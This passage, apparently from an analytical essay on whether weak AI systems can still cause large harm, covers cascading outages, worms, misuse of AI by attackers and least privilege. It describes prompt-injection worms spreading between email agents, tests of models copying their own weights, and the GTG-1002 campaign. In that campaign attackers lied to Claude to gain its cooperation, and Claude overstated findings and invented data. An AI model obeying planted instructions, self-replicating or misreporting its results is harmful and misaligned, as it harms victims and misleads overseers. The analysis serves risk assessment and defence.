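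Officials rejected both ideas. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that this was neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated action by a foreign state. Duffy said SMART, the FAA's new AI tool, played no part in the flight stoppage. Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI tools as the cause of its outage. According to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors* (2026), Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, talked to experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA and then said he did not believe runaway AI agents were responsible.

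In a different account, AI contributed to the outages indirectly. Advanced models had found so many security flaws in existing software that organisations were rushing to install corrections, known as patches, before attackers could use the flaws. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Warner's office linked the NSA and bank outages to badly installed patches of this kind. She also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same.

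If that account is right, the AI models did what people asked, and the failures were in ordinary software and in how people changed it. The evidence is still thin. Warner called his assessment preliminary, and the NSA's public statement does not mention AI, as IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* points out. The account also does not cover every outage. Microsoft traced its outage to a July update, and Warner said the flight stoppage came from physical work on the FAA's lines, according to WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*.

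The outages may have had no common cause. Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about online services, received more US reports that week than in any other week of the past year. Yet it recorded three major outages over 30 days, fewer than the typical five, according to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026). Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer Walker interviewed, considers cascading failures a decades-old problem. She compares them to a broken traffic light, which sends drivers into side streets until the whole district is jammed.

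### The reply from high reliability theory

High reliability theory is a well-known rival to Perrow's pessimism. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began the work behind it in the 1980s. They studied organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents, including US air traffic control, a nuclear power station and navy aircraft carriers.

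They found that these organisations could do what Perrow thought impossible. On a carrier's flight deck, officers give the orders in normal conditions, but any sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing, so authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. The organisations also trained constantly, kept spare equipment and staff, and rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes.

The flight stoppage partly supports each side. When it began, about 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and controllers brought them down safely despite patchy radio and radar. Performance like this impressed the Berkeley group. But the FAA had been less careful about the network that connects its control rooms. A technician had forced through an installation that was going badly, and Duffy admitted that the agency should have overseen its contractor better.

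Scott Sagan compared high reliability theory with Perrow's theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He had expected high reliability theory to do well, since there had been no accidental nuclear war, but he found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was in fact a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases, and at one in Wisconsin somebody had wired it wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

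High reliability theory is a reply to Perrow, but it doesn't support the claim that an AI system's capability limits the harm its failure can cause. If the theory is right, people can keep simple faults from causing disasters through training, monitoring and the power to halt operations. That protection comes from the organisation around the system, and it costs money. A developer who releases a weak AI system to the public can't assume that every hospital or small business that connects it to other systems will be as careful as the crew of an aircraft carrier.

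### Circuit breakers and other ways to decouple

Another approach is to loosen the coupling. Markets usually do this with *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading when prices move too far or too fast. The best evidence for them comes from the Flash Crash. At 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, after which buyers returned and prices began to recover. The wider US circuit breakers did not trigger that day because the market as a whole had not fallen by the required 10%. Regulators later lowered that threshold to 7% and added separate limits for individual shares.

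The record since then is mixed. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% rule halted US trading on four days, and on three of them the market still closed more than 7% down. Those falls don't show that the rule failed, because a pause can break a loop between trading programs but can't undo bad news. On 24 August 2015, the limits for individual shares and funds caused 1,278 halts, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling, so the rule may have made prices fall faster.

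Physical separation worked better during the 2003 blackout. Quebec kept its power because its grid connected to its neighbours through direct-current links, which do not pass on sudden power swings as ordinary lines do. The FAA also steadied its network in 2026 after L3Harris blocked traffic from the El Dorado site and another in Texas.

Dividing a system into sealed zones limits how far a cascade can spread, even when $R$ is above 1. If 10,000 servers are split evenly into ten sealed zones, a fault that starts in one zone can stop at most 1,000 of them. However, a busy zone can't use a quiet zone's spare capacity, so each zone needs more of its own. Microsoft plans to make its zones smaller and to change how it redirects traffic, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Its existing barriers should have contained the November failure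 but didn't, so the new ones will need regular tests under heavy load.

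## Simple programs that copy themselves

A weak program usually has only the access that people give it. The main exception is a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another across a network. A worm can enter computers without their owners' permission, and it doesn't need to plan, because its author has already found a flaw that many computers share and written out the steps for exploiting it. Each copy only has to find another computer with that flaw. Every infected computer adds its own processor and network connection, so the worm gains power without becoming more capable.

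Most worms are deliberate attacks, so the harm they do isn't a failure in the sense used here. But like other ordinary software, they show how much damage a program can do without intelligence. Most of the damage from the Morris worm, though, was a mistake.

### How fast a worm spreads

Let $N$ be the number of computers with the flaw and $I$ the number that have the worm so far. Let $\beta$ be the number of new infections each copy causes per second while nearly all of its targets are still clean. The standard model, called logistic, is then

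$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta I\left(1 - \frac{I}{N}\right)$$

The part in brackets is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has not yet reached. At first it is close to 1, and the number of copies doubles every $\ln 2/\beta$ seconds. Later, more and more attempts reach computers that already have the worm, and growth slows as $I$ approaches $N$.

Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, is an unusually well-measured example. It attacked a Microsoft database program by sending itself to random internet addresses. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that it doubled every 8.5 seconds during its first minute, which makes $\beta$ about 0.082 per second. At that rate, one infected computer would become 75,000, roughly the number they observed, in a little over 16 doublings, or about 140 seconds.

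That calculation leaves out the levelling off. In the logistic model, only half of the 75,000 are infected after 140 seconds, and 90% after 165. The real worm took longer, passing 90% within ten minutes.

The model overestimates how fast the worm spread because it assumes that every copy keeps sending at full speed. Early on, an average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, so 75,000 copies should have tried 300 million a second. The measured peak, after about three minutes, was 55 million a second. By then the copies were competing for the same network links, and some networks had shut down under the load. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a slide presentation, says that the worm's growth followed the textbook pattern for only about 40 seconds. One infected computer would have become 26 in that time, too few to clog the internet, so the worm had probably reached many machines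 before those 40 seconds began.

### Slammer

Slammer was 376 bytes long, about the length of two text messages, and contained no instructions to destroy or steal anything. Its author had made two mistakes in the random number generator that picked addresses, so any one copy could reach only part of the internet, but different copies started from different numbers and covered the rest. Code Red, a worm from 2001, was about ten times larger and had to wait for its targets to respond. Its infections doubled every 37 minutes, which was about 260 times as long as Slammer's took to double.

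The harm came from the flood of copies. Airlines cancelled flights. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a second article by the same team, mentions reports of failures in Bank of America's cash machines and in emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington. The team thought the effects would probably have been far more severe if the worm had carried malicious code or attacked more popular software. The worm's author could have made either change without making the program more intelligent.

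Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, but tens of thousands of machines still lacked it. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's messages, which relieved the congestion but came too late to limit the spread. If owners clean and protect infected machines at a rate of $\gamma$ per second, a new worm dies out only when $\gamma$ is greater than $\beta$. For Slammer, owners would have had to clean each machine within about 12 seconds on average, which no human staff could do.

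### The Morris worm

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm on 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, he wanted to expose weak security with a program that spread widely without interfering with normal computer use. Before copying itself onto a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response.

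He had badly underestimated how often copies would try the same machine. Spafford (1991), who helped fight the worm at Purdue University, notes in *The Internet Worm Incident* that one computer at the University of Chicago recorded over 225 attempts in a single night. Under the one-in-seven rule, a vulnerable computer that received that many would have ended up running about 32 extra copies. Spafford describes the rule a little differently, with one copy in seven never checking for others, and thinks it was probably the main reason machines became overloaded.

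The overload was a failure in the strict sense, because Morris had tried to design the worm to prevent it. When he saw the result, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm. But the clogged network delayed the instructions for more than a day.

News reports said that the 1988 Morris worm infected 6,000 computers, but the evidence for that number is weak. GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, traced it to an estimate that 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected. Somebody then applied that rate to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number at 1,000 to 3,000 and the cost at $100,000 to $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have.

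University programmers ended the outbreak by taking apart captured copies and publishing fixes. Most sites were clear within two days. Some had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which made it harder for the fixes to reach them.

### WannaCry

WannaCry, which spread on 12 May 2017, was *ransomware*, a program that locks a computer and demands payment to unlock it. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Health Service (NHS) in England was not its specific target. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) still found disruption in at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked 34 trusts out of some of their devices. The other 46 reported disruption for reasons such as shutting down their own email as a precaution.

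Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at over 19,000. The health department later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. A 2019 study of hospital records, led by Saira Ghafur, found no increase in deaths, but called mortality a crude measure of patient harm.

The health service's technology agency had told trusts in March and April to install a patch for the flaw. The health department had no formal way to check whether they had. When the agency inspected 88 trusts before the attack, none passed its security assessment.

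A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped WannaCry that evening, partly by luck. Each copy tried to contact a particular web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. Hutchins registered the address to study the worm, which stopped new copies from locking computers. This one action worked everywhere because every copy contained the same check. Of the 34 trusts locked out, 29 were in two regions that NHS England believes the worm reached before Hutchins acted.

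### NotPetya and the ten-billion-dollar estimate

NotPetya began to spread on 27 June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and soon reached multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files. The US and British governments blamed Russia in February 2018, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*.

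Skilled people wrote NotPetya, but they may not have controlled where it went. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* says that Russia lost control of it and that it also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. If so, part of the damage resulted from a failure as well as an attack. Nobody found a switch that could stop NotPetya everywhere. It spread mainly inside company networks, and it stopped when it ran out of connected computers or staff disconnected them. Repairs took much longer, and the shipping company Maersk said it had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days.

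Most accounts, including a study of cyber insurance by Bateman (2020), put the total loss from NotPetya at $10 billion. The figure comes from a White House assessment with no published method, which Tom Bossert, a former official, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, collected loss estimates for 24 major cyber attacks and accepts $10 billion as the most credible for NotPetya, citing the narrow range of the other estimates, from $8 billion to $10 billion. However, the $8 billion estimate was Johansmeyer's own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. He also excludes as an outlier a range of $3 billion to $57 billion from the research organisation RAND, though a range that wide may reflect how little anyone knows about the loss.

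Individual losses provide a partial check on the $10 billion estimate. Six of the largest corporate victims reported losing about $2.3 billion in total. Irregular Warfare Initiative gives much higher losses for two of the six, nearly $2 billion for the drug company Merck and roughly $1 billion for FedEx, which would bring the total to about $4 billion. Insured losses came to just under $3.3 billion, according to Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss*, but these overlap with the companies' losses. Many sources say that Ukraine lost 0.5% of its national output, or $560 million. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* could trace this figure only to what the country's finance minister called his "boldest assumption". The evidence supports a loss of several billion dollars, and $10 billion is plausible but unproven.

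Johansmeyer puts WannaCry's cost at $4 billion and Slammer's at $1 billion, though the sources for these figures are also weak. He argues that even the worst cyber attacks have cost little compared with natural disasters, and that they have become rarer, with 14 of his 24 cases occurring by 2004. This record is a good reason to doubt that a worm will ruin a country. But a few billion dollars is still a lot of harm from a program that cannot reason, and harm on that scale is evidence against both the single-failure and total-harm readings.

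### Instructions that spread between AI agents

AI agents are language models connected to tools such as email so that they can act for people. Text can spread between agents the way a self-copying program spreads between computers. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in an incoming email as an instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. If the sentence makes the agent copy it into outgoing messages, it can spread to other agents.

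Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 in *Here Comes the AI Worm*. They built email assistants on several models, including Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4, and sent them messages containing text of this kind. The assistants copied the text into their replies and also sent spam or leaked personal details. The researchers named the technique Morris II, after the 1988 worm. They tested it only in their laboratory, on assistants that handled email without a person's approval.

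*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs and shared images. An altered image given to one agent reached nearly all the others in about 30 rounds of chat. If the number of affected agents had doubled every round, this would have taken 20 rounds, so the spread was close to the exponential growth in the early part of the infection model. The agents all used the same small AI model, which helps explain why an image that worked on one worked on the rest.

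In January 2026, a public online forum called Moltbook let agents read one another's posts. The security company Wiz soon found that outsiders could edit posts and get into Moltbook's database, which held access keys for about 1.5 million registered agents. Moltbook closed the hole within hours. This was a mistake in an ordinary database, but someone who found it before Wiz could have shown the same instruction to many agents at once. Wiz also found that only about 17,000 people owned these accounts, so the number of agents overstates the number of people exposed.

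The text that spreads in these cases has no capability of its own. The agents need enough skill to follow it, which ordinary email assistants already had in 2024. A more capable agent might recognise the trick more often, or it might do more damage when it doesn't.

### Models that copy themselves

An agent could also spread by copying its own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto another computer. This takes far more skill than repeating a message. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides the job into four parts: getting money and computing power, taking the weights from where they are stored, installing them on new machines, and keeping the copies running. It tests these parts separately, with 86 tasks in 20 groups.

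Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had better than even odds of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and take weights from places with simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves.

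That conclusion applied to models from early 2025. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, AISI said two newer models had succeeded on more than 60% of its replication tests, compared with about 5% for the models of 2023. It had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously, and it thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Models have improved since then, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. The tests also don't measure how well a model would combine the steps while defenders tried to stop it.

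Size is another obstacle. A model with 700 billion parameters takes up 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, sending one copy would take more than 15 hours, while sending Slammer would take about 30 microseconds. The receiving computer would also need several specialised chips, which few machines have, so $N$ in the infection model would be small. The computer's owner would have a good chance of noticing the traffic, the electricity use or the bill. Smaller models can run on a laptop, but they are generally worse at the other steps.

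A weak model can't complete the steps needed to copy its own weights, so capability does limit this kind of spread. A model's weakness offers much less protection against instructions that spread by message. The provider already runs the model for every agent that receives the message, so no weights have to be copied.

### Whether the old defences would work

Patches ended the Morris worm, and timely patching would have prevented most of the damage from Slammer and WannaCry. Prompt injection has no comparable patch, because it exploits the way language models read text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Developers can train models to resist known tricks, which lowers $\beta$ but not to zero.

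An instruction that spreads between agents would also be harder to filter. Operators could block Slammer easily because its messages all looked alike and used a channel that hardly anyone else needed. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if a worm used a common service such as the web, blocking that service could do more harm than the worm. Messages between agents travel through email and chat, which people can't easily switch off. Agents might also reword an instruction each time they pass it on, leaving no fixed phrase to block.

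Companies can have more central control over AI agents than anyone had over past worms. Slammer's hosts had thousands of different owners, but a company that runs one model for millions of agents can suspend them all at once, much as OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update. The company could build this kill switch in advance, whereas WannaCry's had to be discovered. Using it would also interrupt all the useful work the agents were doing, and it would not stop agents that run openly released models on their owners' computers.

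Users can also stop the instruction from spreading by approving messages before their agents send them. Suppose each misled agent would mislead five others, but people catch nine out of ten bad messages. Each misled agent then misleads 0.5 others on average, and by the cascade formula $1/(1-R)$, an outbreak that starts with one agent ends with about two misled agents in total. If people get careless and catch only seven out of ten, the average rises to 1.5, and the instruction can keep spreading until few agents are left to mislead.

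## Weak systems in the hands of capable attackers

The NotPetya malware had no intelligence, and it did so much damage partly because skilled people wrote it. A tool can also help skilled people do work they could never do alone. For example, a forger with perfect handwriting can't produce a convincing document without suitable paper. A machine that makes the paper would let him do so, even if it couldn't write.

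Releasing weak systems to the public exposes people to deliberate misuse as well as malfunction. Misuse is not in itself a failure, but some misuse involves a failure in the strict sense. If a developer trains a model to refuse criminal work and an attacker gets it to comply, the developer did not intend that behaviour and would have prevented it.

### Attacks as chains of steps

Suppose an attack succeeds only if every one of its steps does. A thief who wants to profit from a company's data has to get in, find something valuable, take it out and turn it into money. If the steps are independent and succeed with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_k$, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

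$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Suppose a tool raises the chance of success at one step from 0.1 to 0.5 and doesn't affect the others. Suppose also that an expert has a 0.8 probability of completing all the other steps, and a novice has a 0.01 probability.

| Attacker | Without the tool | With the tool | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Novice | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

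*Uplift* is how much a tool raises a person's chance of success over their chance without it. Suppose a tool raises a novice's chance from 0.1% to 0.5% and an expert's from 8% to 40%. The uplift is fivefold for both when measured as a ratio, but 80 times larger for the expert when measured as a difference.

The model assumes that the expert starts out no better than the novice at the step the tool helps with, which is often untrue. If the expert already had a 0.5 chance there and the tool raised it to 0.6, the expert's overall chance would go from 0.40 to 0.48. That is a ratio of only 1.2, though the increase of 0.08 is still 20 times the novice's. The model also leaves out the skill it takes to use a tool well, the amount of harm a success does, and the way steps affect one another. For example, an attacker whom defenders notice at one step will probably fail at the next.

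If there were more than 80 novices for every expert, the novices' combined gain would be larger than the experts'. People can also try repeatedly. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the novice's chance of at least one success rises from 63% to 99%, provided that each attempt takes little money and effort and nobody catches him.

### A drug-design program that proposed poisons

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who design drugs by computer, described changing one of their programs to favour molecules it predicted would be toxic, instead of penalising them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review that recounts the experiment, says the program generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the program predicted would be even more toxic.

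Nobody made any of these molecules, so the experiment didn't test whether the predictions were right. It showed that people who already had the program and knew how to change it could now find candidates quickly. A person who wanted to use the list would still need to make a substance and get it to victims without dying or being arrested first. For most people those steps are close to impossible, and a longer list of candidates doesn't help with them. A well-equipped state laboratory might be able to use the list, but it already knows about chemical weapons that work. It is therefore unclear how much the program would help anyone, even though what it does is impressive.

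### A trial with laboratory novices

Language models might help with the laboratory steps that a list of molecules does not cover. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this so far. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work without guidance on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to have the internet without language models, and the other 77 to have the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off.

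Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

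Some other results suggest a modest benefit. In the language-model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. The language-model group also had more people reach 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical model gave an estimated uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after low completion rates weakened the planned one, which is a reason to give it less weight.

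Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The language models often gave wrong answers on a task that required exact choices of materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot a bad answer or ask a better question, as an expert would. If so, the expert's uplift could be larger than the novice's even as a ratio, which the simple chain model doesn't allow for. But the trial included no experts, so this remains a hypothesis. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it tested.

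### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

More practised attackers used a language model for espionage in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Its operators got Claude to cooperate by lying about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" and, in the ten days after it detected the operation, banned the accounts it identified.

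Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets, approved each move from scouting a target to breaking in, and decided which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes.

However, Claude's share of the work does not measure the uplift it gave the group. If the human's ten minutes covered a step that Claude could not do, the attack would have failed without them. No one knows, either, how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into using its usual methods.

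Claude also made many mistakes, such as overstating its findings and sometimes inventing data. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operators' skill made up for this weakness, because professionals can test a password and move on. It would be a bigger obstacle for someone who trusts the model's output.

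Outside experts doubted parts of the account. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, told *Ars Technica* that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people who publicised such studies of trying to get open models regulated out of existence. The report also lacks the technical traces, such as network addresses, that security companies usually publish so that others can check for the same attackers. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two newer models could complete simulated break-ins from start to finish, which weakens doubts about how much an AI can do alone but does not resolve the doubts about what happened in 2025.

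The campaign is an imperfect test of the capability-limit claim because Claude adapted its actions to what it found, and so wasn't strictly a weak system. It is better evidence of how skilled people compensate for an unreliable tool. Almost everything else the attackers used was standard, openly available security software.

### Criminals with modest tools

In early 2026 a Russian-speaking attacker or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network, in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that the attacker used several commercial AI services and took about five weeks. The attacker got in through login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords, and exploited no flaw in the firewalls' software. Amazon's researchers rated the attacker's skill as low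 to medium, according to The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says*.

Later that year the main worry was ARTEX, a free program for *penetration testing*, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. An anonymous developer released it in July. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and passes its work to whichever model the operator connects. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI said in an alert on 13 November that criminals and other attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and that some had gained privileged access to a network within three hours. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that attackers most often used cheap models from DeepSeek's Flash family rather than the most capable models.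 The developer withdrew ARTEX in October but could not recall the copies already in circulation, which thousands of people may have saved.

Coverage of the alert sometimes confused attempts with successes. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that a campaign against customers of a cloud backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) points out that this was the number of accounts the attackers tried. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) cites the security company Huntress's count of at least 162 break-ins, or about 7% of the attempts. It also describes a Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX on more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine, under 5%. Both counts are minimums, but even these success rates are good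 enough for attackers whose software makes the attempts.

In the best-known ARTEX case, attackers took personal data on more than 67,000 people from seven South Korean financial firms. Three of the banks had together spent about $92 million on security the year before, but the attackers avoided their core networks and got in through systems for staff, contractors and loan agents. Regulators saw no sign that the stolen data could be used directly to make payments, but they warned that fraudsters might use it to deceive the victims (The Korea Times, *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, 2026).

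AI helped a criminal ring in Seoul break into organisations, but it didn't make the ring good at extortion. Police say seven people stole 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals, universities and golf courses. The alleged ringleader had taught himself hacking from blogs and YouTube and had worked in penetration testing. He began to rely heavily on AI in August 2026, which greatly expanded the operation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. The ring then demanded a total of about $272,000 from 38 of its victims, but only one paid, and it paid $226, according to Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt*, which cites the broadcaster SBS. The harm to the victims was greater than that sum suggests, because the ring had copied their patients' and students' records.

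The FBI said that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The known cases better support the FBI's other point, that small groups can now run many attacks at once. The Seoul ringleader had professional experience, and state-backed spies are not novices. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said that such tools "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers or the flaws they target, only the speed and scale of attacks. In the chain model, this means the tools raise the number of attempts more than the chance that each one succeeds.

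When attackers can make more attempts, they also reach different victims. The security researcher Florian Roth, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. An AI agent is cheap enough to use for studying a small firm's forgotten web pages, so obscurity no longer protects anyone.

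### Whether the attacker's skill sets the limit

A defender of the capability-limit claim could say that none of these cases count against it, because the attacker's capability limits the harm. A novice with a list of poisons would still have to obtain one, and the Seoul ring's software couldn't make anyone pay.

That is true of the novice, but anyone who argues this has accepted the claim. Safety would then depend on other people's conduct, as it does with the random number generator wired to a missile, and a public release makes the system available to the most capable attackers along with everyone else. The attacker's skill also doesn't explain the increase in harm, because the expert in the table is equally skilled with and without the tool, so the tool accounts for the whole rise from 0.08 to 0.40.

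The objection is right that low capability gives some protection. A tool that helps with only one step, even perfectly, leaves the novice with at most a 0.01 chance of success, while a tool that could do every step well would make him as dangerous as the expert. A tool's weakness therefore keeps it from turning large numbers of unskilled people into serious attackers, but it does much less to hold back the smaller number who already have the skill.

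### Uplift over existing tools

A fair estimate of a tool's harm compares it with what attackers would have used otherwise. Suppose a free program already raises the chance of success at the difficult step from 0.1 to 0.4, and a new AI tool raises it to 0.5. Success is five times as likely with the AI tool as by hand, but only 1.25 times as likely as with the free program. The second figure measures what releasing the AI tool adds.

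Attackers have good alternatives to AI. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attack code, has been free for two decades. When criminals began using an AI tool called HexStrike in 2025, its developer accepted a comparison with Metasploit but said that his program could also adapt its strategy to the target, according to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*. At the time nobody had tested HexStrike independently, so nobody knew how much this ability added.

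The FBI confirmed that AI played a part in $632 million of the $8.6 billion that Americans reported losing to investment scams in 2025, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports. The true share may well be higher, since victims often can't tell whether AI was used. But some of those scams would have worked without AI, so the $632 million isn't an estimate of the losses AI added.

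Hong and colleagues rightly gave their control group internet access instead of nothing. A similar trial for cyberattacks could give professional testers and beginners the same practice networks, with either their usual tools or a new one. It could record the time taken and the number of targets, as well as whether the attacks succeeded.

Measuring this way is risky because the baseline moves with each release. If five successive releases each multiply an attacker's chance of success by 1.25, each one looks harmless, but together they roughly triple that chance. Developers who release systems step by step would need to compare each one with a fixed early baseline as well as with its predecessor.

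### What AI does for defenders

Anthropic argues that the abilities attackers exploited in Claude also make it valuable for defence, and says its investigators relied on Claude to analyse the evidence on GTG-1002. The Seoul police used an AI system to sort logs and caught all seven suspects within four months of opening the case. According to The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos has found thousands of serious software flaws for defenders to fix, although such fixes, when hurried, may have contributed to the bank and NSA outages of November 2026.

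In the chain model, an attacker has to complete every step, so defenders can stop an attack by disrupting any one of them. If defenders make one step five times less likely to succeed, the expert with the tool has a 0.08 chance of success, down from 0.40. Defenders don't always need AI for this. A second login check, such as a code from a phone, would probably have stopped much of the firewall campaign. The new attack tools are also easier to detect because they act quickly rather than stealthily, and they are likely to run into decoy systems set up to catch them.

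Speed is harder to counter. Roth told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour. A bank can automate that decision or pay staff to make it at any hour, but the golf courses on the Seoul ring's list probably can't do either.

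## Modest systems with dangerous tools or privileged access

An organisation often gives a program it installs access to its systems by changing a single setting. If the program then malfunctions, it can do damage that would take a criminal weeks of skilled work, because a criminal would first have to gain that access. The harm from one failure depends on what the program can change, how fast it acts, whether a person can intervene, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

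Suppose a faulty program deletes $v$ records a second from a database of $M$ records. A person stops it after $t$ seconds, and backups restore a share $u$ of what it deleted. The permanent loss is

$$L = (1-u)\min(M, vt)$$

If a system deletes 1,000 records a second from a database of 10 million, a person who stops it after five minutes limits the deletion to 300,000 records. If backups restore 99% of those, 3,000 are permanently lost. But many databases accept a single command that deletes everything. Reaction time then makes no difference, and the same backups leave 100,000 records missing. If the backups are stored inside the database, nothing can be restored ($u = 0$) and all 10 million records are lost.

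Like the cascade formula, this one has no term for capability, and a program with no intelligence can cause the full loss.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard way to reduce $M$ is to apply *least privilege*, the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. A program that prints sales reports, for example, needs to read the sales records but not delete them.

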